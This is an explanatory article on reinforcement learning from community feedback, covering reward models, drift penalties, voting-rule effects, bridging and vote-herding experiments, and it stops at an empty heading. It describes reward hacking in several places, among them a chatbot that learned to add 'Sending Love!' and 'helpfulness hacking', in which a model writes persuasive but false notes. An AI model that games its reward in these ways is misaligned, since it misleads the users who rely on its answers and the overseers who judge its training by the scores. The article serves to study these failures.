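# Reinforcement learning from community feedback: training language models on the pooled judgements of groups

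## What community feedback is and how a model is trained on it

Community feedback training is a method for adjusting a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, so that a group of people would rate its answers highly. The group may be the visitors of a website that compares chatbots, the members of a programming forum, the volunteers who rate explanatory notes under social media posts, or the scientists of a field. Developers pool the group's votes, ratings, reactions or citations into one number per answer, called the reward, and adjust the model so that its answers receive higher rewards. The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique for turning a raw language model into an assistant, and uses most of the same techniques. It differs from RLHF in who does the judging and under what conditions.

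### From votes to a reward

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it as an example of how people's preferences are recorded. Suppose a developer has thousands of these votes and wants to train a model whose answers would win such votes. Each vote for one side yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person judged better. The developer cannot ask visitors to vote on every answer that the policy (the language model being trained) writes during training, so a reward model predicts how people would judge each answer and supplies the training score.

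The training then runs in three steps.

1. Collect the group's judgements and turn them into preference pairs.
2. Fit the reward model to those pairs, so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score.
3. Let the policy write answers to many prompts, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers can repeat the steps with fresh human judgements of the improved policy's answers, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes. Within one round, though, no person reviews anything after step 1, so in step 3 the policy can learn to exploit any mistake the reward model makes about the group.

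The target is what the developer wants from the answers, such as accuracy or usefulness. The proxy is the measured score that stands in for it during training. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy without a matching rise in the target. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example from Meta, where researchers trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to its messages. When they gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

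### The Bradley–Terry formula

A vote compares two answers, while a reward is a number for one. Most reward models get from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If 70% of voters prefer A, the formula holds when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference is zero for an even split and about 2.2 when 90% prefer A.

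Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The loss for each vote is −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the voter's choice. If 70% of voters chose A and 30% chose B, the average loss per vote is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.61 when A's score is 0.85 higher, and 0.73 when it is 2 higher. The loss is higher at a gap of 2 because the formula then gives too low a probability to the votes for B. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the predicted split matches the real one.

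The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. This is why, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out, raters do not need to give consistent absolute marks. It also means that a high reward does not guarantee a good answer. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the others shown, and that sometimes all of them are wrong.

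The formula also places all answers on a single line. If A beats B with 70% and B beats C with 70%, the gaps add up to 1.69 and A must beat C with about 84%. Real groups may not vote that way. *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's textbook lists ways people break the assumptions: their preferences drift, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles, and have several dimensions that the formula reduces to one number. The formula also gives the same gap, 0.85, whether each person wavers and picks A over B 70% of the time, or 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. Other pooling rules treat these two cases differently, including bridging, which gives extra weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

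### The penalty for drifting

A reward model has learned from the answers people voted on, and there is little reason to trust it on text that looks nothing like them. Developers therefore usually deduct something from the reward when the policy moves away from the model it started as, the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the usual form:

training reward = reward model's score − β × KL(policy, reference)

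KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. In practice, the training program draws an answer from the policy, calculates its log-probability under both models, and subtracts the reference's value from the policy's. If the policy gives the answer four times the probability the reference does, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.05, a value Lambert quotes from a current open-source training library, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.07.

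The developer's choice of β, in which the voters have no part, can turn a moderate majority into near-certainty. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward gap between them is the 0.85 from the 70% vote. At β = 1, the best policy favours A by 7 to 3, the same split as the voters. At β = 0.1, it favours A by about 4,800 to 1.

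By 2026 many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents had dropped the penalty. Lambert lists two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and explains the wider trend by noting that over-optimisation is much less of a danger when a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics, than with a learned reward model. That argument for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to a reward fitted to votes, because such a reward is a learned reward model.

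### Two ways to optimise

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the policy write a batch of answers to the same prompt. (The "group" is this batch, not a group of people.) Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy, and a drift penalty is usually added. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without absolute scores. The policy proposes several research ideas, a second model compares every idea with every other, and the reward is the share of comparisons an idea wins. With four ideas in a clear order, the shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the four ideas are all poor or all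 brilliant.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without a separate reward model. The closed form for the best policy also works backwards: from a policy and its reference one can compute the reward for which that policy would be ideal, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives the resulting loss for one preference pair:

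loss = −ln σ(β ln[policy(chosen)/reference(chosen)] − β ln[policy(rejected)/reference(rejected)])

Here σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Steps 2 and 3 of the loop thus become ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs, and β again sets how close the policy stays to its starting point. One known weakness is that the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster.

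### How this differs from hired labellers

In ordinary RLHF the judges are paid workers. According to Lambert, a developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions that cover many corner cases, and the judgements arrive in weekly batches. A small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and the developer should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the evaluators need training to agree with one another on the criteria. Much of the consistency in such data therefore comes from the instructions.

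A forum member who upvotes an answer isn't following written guidelines. Advocates of community feedback consider this an advantage. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users, and Tong and colleagues argue that individual annotations cannot reflect what a community prefers. Both points have some merit, but a larger group isn't necessarily more representative, because people choose whether to vote. Users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on roughly 0.1% of messages, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye.

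A less discussed technical difference is that forum votes concern answers that humans wrote, sometimes years earlier, while RLHF works best, in Lambert's account, when people judge answers from the model in training or a close relative of it. Developers try to make up for this by adding the model's own text to the data. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on supportive replies in mental health forums, built preference pairs from Reddit votes and added pairs in which a top human comment counted as chosen and the model's reply as rejected. No forum member had voted on the model's replies, so the labels on the added pairs come from the developers' assumption that the human comments were better, which may well be true, rather than from community feedback.

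### One abbreviation, several methods

The abbreviation RLCF has caused some confusion because *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) used it for training code-writing models on feedback from a compiler, the program that translates source code and reports its errors. Learning from community votes is older than the phrase "community feedback", and earlier work called it RLHF. For instance, *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (2024) used scores from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, instead of hired labellers' judgements.

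The phrase "reinforcement learning from community feedback" dates from June 2025, when *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method for Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts. The paper contrasted the method with RLHF and its "small group of labelers", but did not test it experimentally. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has since built a note-writing model with extra training on Community Notes data. In March 2026, Tong and colleagues used the same phrase for a model trained on citation counts.

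In July 2025, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) used the abbreviation RLCF for a different method, "Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback". A checklist there is a list of yes/no requirements for one prompt, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?", and the reward is a weighted average of how well an answer meets them. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the checklists and graded the answers, with small programs helping where a requirement could be tested exactly. People supplied the prompts, which came from real chatbot conversations, but none of the judgements. The two methods would overlap if a group wrote its own checklist. The names "community feedback training" and "checklist feedback training" avoid the ambiguity of the shared abbreviation.

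### The kinds of signal

The records that developers use differ a good deal in who made them and how much thought went in.

| Signal | Who judges | What they see | What judging costs them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes on answers | Visitors to a comparison site, or a chatbot's users | Two answers to the same prompt, side by side | Reading both answers and one click |
| Upvotes and downvotes | Forum members | One answer in a thread, often with its current score | One click, with or without careful reading |
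| Ratings with reasons | Registered volunteers | A post and the note someone proposes to attach to it | Reading the note, picking a grade and perhaps ticking reasons; opening the sources is optional |
| Reactions | The person to whom the answer is addressed | The answer, in the middle of their own conversation | A long press on the message |
| Citations | Authors of later papers | A finished paper, often along with its reputation | Anything from one line in a bibliography to months of work that builds on the paper |
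| Checklists | Whoever writes the requirements, then a judge (a language model that applies them) | The writer sees the prompt and sometimes sample answers; the judge sees one answer and one requirement | Writing the list once, then only computing time |

Only side-by-side votes arrive as preference pairs. Other kinds of feedback have to be converted, and each conversion adds an assumption. Raw citation counts favour old papers and crowded fields, so Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and year and kept pairs in which one had clearly more citations. That gave them 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Instead of using pairs, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a message receives a heart, with every message that had none as a negative example. Only one message in a thousand received a heart, so most of the negative examples are probably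 messages that somebody didn't bother to react to.

Ratings with reasons carry the most information per judgement. Community Notes raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags such as "Incorrect information". For notes that an AI system drafts, they can also suggest revisions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Metz, Lindner and colleagues surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and concluded that the pairwise comparison, which RLHF relies on, is a very limited way for people to express what they want. A tag at least records why a rater objected, which the reward model would otherwise have to infer from votes.

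### What a group can judge

A rater looking at a note under a misleading post can see that the note is short and calm and, if the group requires notes to link to a source, can check that it does. These checks don't show whether the source supports the note's claim or whether the source is right.

The calm tone is part of an answer's style, which also includes its length, layout and wording. Readers take in style without extra effort, so every vote partly reflects it, even when the voter didn't mean to judge it. Lambert lists a taste for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the biases that models pick up from people's preferences. Hearts reflect style even more. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model, used alone, would over-weight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone", and the most visible change in the trained chatbot was a bubblier manner. This is a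 strength if the developer wants to train style, because readers are the authority on how they like answers to be written.

The link to a source falls under explicit conventions, which are written rules that a reader can check in the text. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. If two raters disagree about whether the poem follows the rule, they can reread it, and often a program can check for them. X runs a similar automatic test before it lets an AI system publish notes. According to Miller and colleagues, at least 95% of the system's recent notes must contain working links.

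Raters cannot easily check whether a working link leads to a page that supports the note, whether a program handles unusual inputs, or whether a medical answer is correct. Some members of a group can do so, though. A forum member can run the code, and a scientist who builds on a paper may spend months finding out whether its findings are correct. But the reward model receives only the upvote, which looks the same whether the voter ran the code or liked the explanation. Li and colleagues feared from the start that a model trained for helpfulness ratings would learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false. They call this "helpfulness hacking", and they expected the risk to grow as models improve, because a more capable model can assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim, which gives raters more to check.

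## Theory: what is lost when many ratings become one reward

Raters who overlook false claims introduce error into a community reward. Pooling their judgements also introduces error, and would do so even if every rater judged perfectly. When people disagree, no single ranking of answers suits all of them, so a developer who turns their votes into one reward needs a rule for settling the disagreement, and the standard way of fitting a reward model already includes one.

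### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. 60% of a community rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their own ranking, and each pair of answers gets the same number of votes. The win rates are then:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
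| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both rivals by a clear majority, but B has the higher total. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by this total, a voting rule called the Borda count, so it ranks B above A. (The paper uses the average win rate, which gives the same order.) The proof assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

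If A's reward is 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. With those rewards, the formula predicts that B beats A in 58% of votes, but B won only 40%. The error arises because the formula has to place all three answers on a single scale, and B's reward is raised by winning every vote against C. The drift penalty then magnifies the error. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the best policy writes B about 21 times as often as A.

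B may not be the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of the community ranks A last. C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first, yet if C is removed, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever decides which answers go into the pool can therefore reverse the order of two answers by adding or removing a third. The Borda count can also pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules in machine learning, lists among the known faults that RLHF inherits.

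Voters can also exploit the rule. If a little over a third of the first bloc pretend to rank B last, B's total drops below 1.2 and their favourite wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. This would be more of a concern on an open forum than among paid labellers, who have no obvious stake in the result.

The Borda count also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 0.1 units of value from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 1 unit. Mentioning the grant gives the average user 0.12 units, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns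 to leave it out. In effect, the Borda count averages an answer's position in each person's ranking instead of the value each person gets from it. This lets the majority override a minority with an urgent need, though it also limits the influence of a minority with extreme tastes.

If the ways people differ from the average behave like random noise that is independent between answers and equally spread for each, the reward model ranks answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when something that affects the votes is missing from the record, no fixed procedure can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

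They also tested what happens when a dataset mixes two standards. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers took jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpful half, 3.7% after the harmless half and 25.1% after both. When they instead used a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and compared answers by the low end of the range, the rate after training on both halves fell to 13.4%. This model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. A developer can therefore at least detect some disagreement and steer away from it, if the reward model estimates a range of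 scores.

### How much average welfare pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the highest average value that any allowed policy could give users, divided by the average value the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 2 means users get half the average value they could have had. Their bounds on distortion describe the worst case over all possible populations.

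The paper's model assumes that each person gets a value between 0 and 1 from each answer and votes by their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference in value is multiplied by a number s that sets how sharply votes follow values. (The paper calls this number β, but in the training formulas above β is the drift penalty.) The analysis takes one prompt at a time and lets the number of voters grow without limit, so none of the loss comes from a shortage of data.

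If each voter supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 4.6, a person picks their least valued answer over their most valued one 1% of the time, and the floor is about 2.34. A simple example shows why. Suppose 18.7% of people get a value of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 81.3% get 0.1 from each of the rest and nothing from the special one. People in the small group choose the special answer 99% of the time, while people in the large group, whose preference is weak, choose against it only 61% of the time. Every pair of answers therefore splits 50–50, and the votes can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average value is 0.19 and that of each other answer is 0.08. This happens because the vote formula is steepest where values are nearly equal, which gives weak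 preferences more influence on the votes than their size warrants.

Ordinary RLHF does worse than this floor. Without a drift limit, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 at s = 4.6, and for large s it is at least about s. With a drift limit, it can grow exponentially in s. This happens when voters almost always compare answers D and E with a third answer, F, rather than with each other. The reward model fits the many comparisons with F better than the few between D and E, and may rank D and E in the wrong order. This error matters because the policy can't switch to F, which most people like best. The starting model almost never writes F, and the drift limit keeps the policy close to that model, so the policy has to choose between D and E using the bad estimate.

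Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when voters compare answers like those the starting model writes. Forum data looks closer to the bad case, since members vote on human answers that the model might rarely produce. The distortion of RLHF also has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues find this troubling for Arena's leaderboard, because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

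Nash Learning from Human Feedback reaches the floor exactly. It does not use a single reward, and instead searches for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of the votes. In the three-answer example, it picks A.

These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose far less. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, generated one comparison per person, and measured the results against held-out ratings. With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups averaged 1.28. An untrained equal mix of the four coffees scored 1.12, so learning from everyone's votes left that group further from its own optimum than no learning did. A policy given each person's group memberships reduced the figure to 1.08. The researchers had seen the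 coffee data before they chose the groups, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. They also proved that a group's loss approaches zero as its members come to share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give.

### Bridging: separating sides from shared approval

Community Notes pools its ratings by bridging. In the coding that Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe, a rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. A program then fits the following formula, which Li and colleagues give, to all the ratings at once:

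r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r_un is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The program places raters and notes on a line based on which raters tend to agree with each other, where f_u is the rater's position and f_n is the note's. The product of f_u and f_n raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which is the part of its reception that neither generosity nor sides explain. The program has no information about anyone's politics, but according to Li and Bakker, the line it finds on X closely matches left and right.

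Suppose 80% of raters are at +1 on the line and 20% are at −1, and set μ and i_u to zero for simplicity. Everyone in the majority rates a partisan note 1 and everyone in the minority rates it 0, so its plain average is 0.8. To fit these ratings, i_n + f_n must equal 1 and i_n − f_n must equal 0, so i_n and f_n are both 0.5. A second note averages 0.7 on each side, so its i_n is 0.7 and its f_n is zero. Bridging therefore ranks the second note above the partisan one, reversing their order under the plain average. The size of the majority doesn't affect the bridging score, i_n, because it is the midpoint between the two sides' averages.

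That result depends on where zero lies on the line, which the ratings alone do not determine. If the majority is at 0.4 and the minority at −1.6, the formula predicts the same ratings with an i_n of 0.8 for the partisan note, which would then win. The program breaks the tie by penalising large values of i_n. If each side has equally many partisan notes of this kind, that penalty is smallest when the two sides are equally far from zero, as in the example. Other penalties and an uneven supply of notes can move the zero point, so bridging is less exact in practice than in the example.

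The same penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker explain that its strength stays fixed, while the evidence counteracting it grows with every rating. In a simplified version with squared errors, the score is the note's average surplus over the expected rating, multiplied by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of ratings and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a surplus of 0.4 and an illustrative λ of 5, the score is 0.20 after 5 ratings, 0.32 after 20 and 0.38 after 100. This caution is sensible when the platform decides whether to publish a note, but it makes the score less suitable as a training reward, because a good note that arrived late and collected few ratings scores like a mediocre one.

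To get around this, Li and colleagues propose a reward model that would predict how several types of user would rate a note. The developer would then compute i_n from those simulated ratings. Li and colleagues expect a simple version to settle on safe, bland notes, so they suggest an additional reward for novelty.

A note that both sides rate highly can still be false, because every number in the formula comes from ratings rather than from checking the note. If one side rates an accurate note 1 and the other rates it 0.2, it scores 0.6 in the example, below a false note that both sides rate 0.7. Bridging removes errors that come from loyalty to a side, because those end up in the f_u · f_n term. But errors that both sides share, such as trusting a confident summary of a source that nobody opened, end up in i_n. How well the score tracks accuracy therefore depends on which kind of mistake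 raters make more often.

### Attributes the reward leaves out

So far, people have judged fixed answers. Training changes the answers, and it can turn a small flaw in the reward into a large one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a reward that leaves out something people value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) summarises their result as showing that, under certain conditions, this omission leads to an unlimited loss of value, whatever the optimisation method. The loss arises because the things people value compete for a limited resource. Suppose a writer has 10 hours to divide between checking a note and polishing it, and the note's real value is √(hours checking) + √(hours polishing). Raters notice only the polish, so the reward is √(hours polishing).

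| Hours checking | Hours polishing | Reward | Real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the reward and the real value rise together, because the note needed more polish. Beyond the even split, each further gain in reward comes from less checking. With logarithms instead of square roots, the real value would fall without limit as checking approached zero.

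The argument holds only if the omitted attribute trades off against the rewarded ones. If it takes nothing away from them, or tends to increase with them, optimisation does not push it down. In written answers, length limits and the effort of research could plausibly create such a trade-off, but experiments are needed to show how tightly they constrain a language model.

### The over-optimisation curve

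Gao and colleagues measured a curve with the same rise and fall. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) took the place of the public. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

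R = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gain in the gold score over the starting model, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a sets how fast the score rises at first and b how soon it turns down.

The curve's slope is zero at its peak, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain there is b times d. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times the distance at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL at the peak. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve has the following values.

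| d | KL | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Over 80% of the possible gain arrives by a KL of 4, a fifth of the way to the peak. The location of the peak is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to about 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. (The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.)

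Gao and colleagues attribute the disappointing size of the gains and the eventual fall to different causes. They explain the small gains by random error in the reward. If a score is the truth plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, only half of any rise in the score is real. The real part still keeps rising, so this noise can't explain the fall. They suspect the fall comes from answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy eventually reaches lengths where that is false.

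They found that the drift penalty, which developers use to try to prevent the fall, worked no better than stopping early, since the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on the settings. Fresh judgements looked more promising. If training covers the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula adds b × d × ln k to the gain. In the example, four rounds would lift the gain at the old peak from 1.79 to about 4.3. This calculation rests on generous assumptions, including that a and b stay the same in every round. The method also requires people to judge the policy's latest answers, so it could work with Community Notes raters but not with an archive of old forum votes.

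*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when the win rate as judged by GPT-4 replaces the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the average gain in true reward for any method:

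gain ≤ spread × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

The spread is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra drift cannot raise the ceiling and only adds risk. With p at 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful KL from 7.6 to 9.9 and the ceiling by 14%, so votes have steeply diminishing returns even when each one is sincere and well informed. The derivation makes the strong simplification that the quality of each answer is an independent random draw, but a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the public.

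In both sets of experiments, the simulated public was right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation because it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap may be the larger problem for community feedback, and collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't close it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a simplified case in which a fixed checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If training raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers grows from 10% to 40%, the reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. They prove that the complete record of training (every prompt, answer and verdict) looks statistically the same whether or not any accepted answer is wrong. No analysis of that record can therefore reveal the errors, and no correction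 based on it alone can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. They propose an audit, in which someone establishes by other means whether an accepted answer is correct. A reward model fitted to votes gives graded scores and can also mark down good answers, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But the same difficulty arises if voters like a correct answer and a wrong one equally well, because their votes cannot then distinguish the two.

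### What the theory predicts

Readers judge style directly, so training on votes should improve it early and with little drift from the starting model. Where tastes differ, the Borda count should favour answers that few people rank last, and bridging should favour answers that neither side minds, so both should make style more uniform. Continued training should exaggerate whatever the voters rewarded, making answers too long or too cheerful even for the people who first voted for those qualities.

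Pooling should lose very little when raters are checking answers against explicit conventions. If almost everyone who checks a rule reaches the same verdict, the Borda count, the plain average and bridging all put the answers in the same order. When a program does the checking, developers can also train harder before the score becomes misleading. However, training may neglect qualities the rules omit. If a rule requires a working link but the reward ignores the effort of finding a good source, the model should learn to provide working links, but they may be less relevant.

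Training should improve qualities that raters can't easily check, such as accuracy, only while those qualities go along with ones raters can see. Early in training they often will, because careful answers also tend to be clear and well sourced. Once the policy can produce the visible qualities more easily than accuracy itself, approval should keep rising while accuracy levels off or falls. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would make the reward model better at predicting their approval but wouldn't change the gap between approval and accuracy.

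## Studies of votes: what they measure and how well models predict them

Voters on a real forum usually see how earlier readers voted, and they vote only on texts the site has shown them. A text's score therefore reflects early luck and its position on the page as well as its quality, whereas the theory so far treats each vote as one person's own opinion of the text. Researchers have measured these influences by planting fake votes at random. They have also tested how well a model can predict a text's score from its words alone.

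### What one planted vote does

The best-known experiment is Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's "Social Influence Bias", published in *Science* in 2013. They worked with a news site, which they could not name for legal reasons, whose members vote comments up or down much as on Reddit. Over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got one fake upvote, 1,942 got one fake downvote, and the other 95,290 got neither. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that they had to randomise because a comment with a high score may collect more upvotes simply by being good. Random assignment makes the three groups equally good on average, so any later difference between them comes from the fake vote.

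MIT News reports that one fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. Comments given a fake upvote had final scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers responded with upvotes that cancelled them out.

The planted votes could have changed who voted rather than what people thought, for instance by attracting readers who upvote more readily. Taylor and his co-authors followed the same users over time and found little sign of this. Similar users gave a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. This herding appeared under politics, culture and society, and business, but not under economics, IT, general news or "fun". The IT result is mildly good news for developers who train on programming forums, but with only 4,049 comments split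 over seven topics, small effects could have gone undetected.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Their program selected new posts and comments, randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded the score four days later, excluding the program's own vote. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. Across about 96,000 comments, a downvote lowered the final score by 37% on average, while an upvote had no clear effect on the average.

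The two experiments found different effects of downvotes, perhaps partly because the sites order comments differently. The site in the *Science* experiment ordered them by time. Reddit moves low-scoring comments down the page, where fewer readers can correct an unfair vote. But Reddit's ordering should also have helped the upvoted comments, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The effect of herding on training labels depends on who votes first. If the early votes are due to chance, two equally good answers may end up with scores of 10 and 12.5, and the developer records a preference that nobody holds. These errors increase the amount of data the reward model needs, but they don't bias it toward any kind of answer, because lucky answers have no features in common. Early voters may also share a taste, such as a preference for answers short enough to read at once. Herding then amplifies that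 taste, and the reward model learns it as though the whole forum shared it.

Asking voters how much other people's votes influence their own would not help much. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said they were little influenced.

### Timing and exposure

Early comments have more time to collect votes, and high-ranked comments have more readers. When Glenski and Weninger ran their experiment, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and popular threads received thousands. Glenski and Weninger also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who had people rate posts shown in different orders. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed readers a lot of dull material. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences led to inconsistent results.

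The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, an early collection of Reddit votes for training reward models, includes a pair of comments on the same post only if the later comment has the higher score, according to its page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. If a comment from noon has 60 points and one from nine that morning has 40, the dataset records the noon comment as preferred because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the morning comment has the 60 points, the dataset excludes the pair because that comment's lead may come from greater visibility.

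This rule is sensible, but it discards every pair in which the earlier comment won on merit. It also doesn't remove herding, since the noon comment may still have scored well because of a lucky first vote or a well-known author. The later writer could also read the earlier comment and improve on it. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model trained partly on these pairs, picks the preferred answer 72.8% of the time, according to GitCode's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl*, a copy of the model's description. Guessing would score 50%.

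### Which wording earns approval

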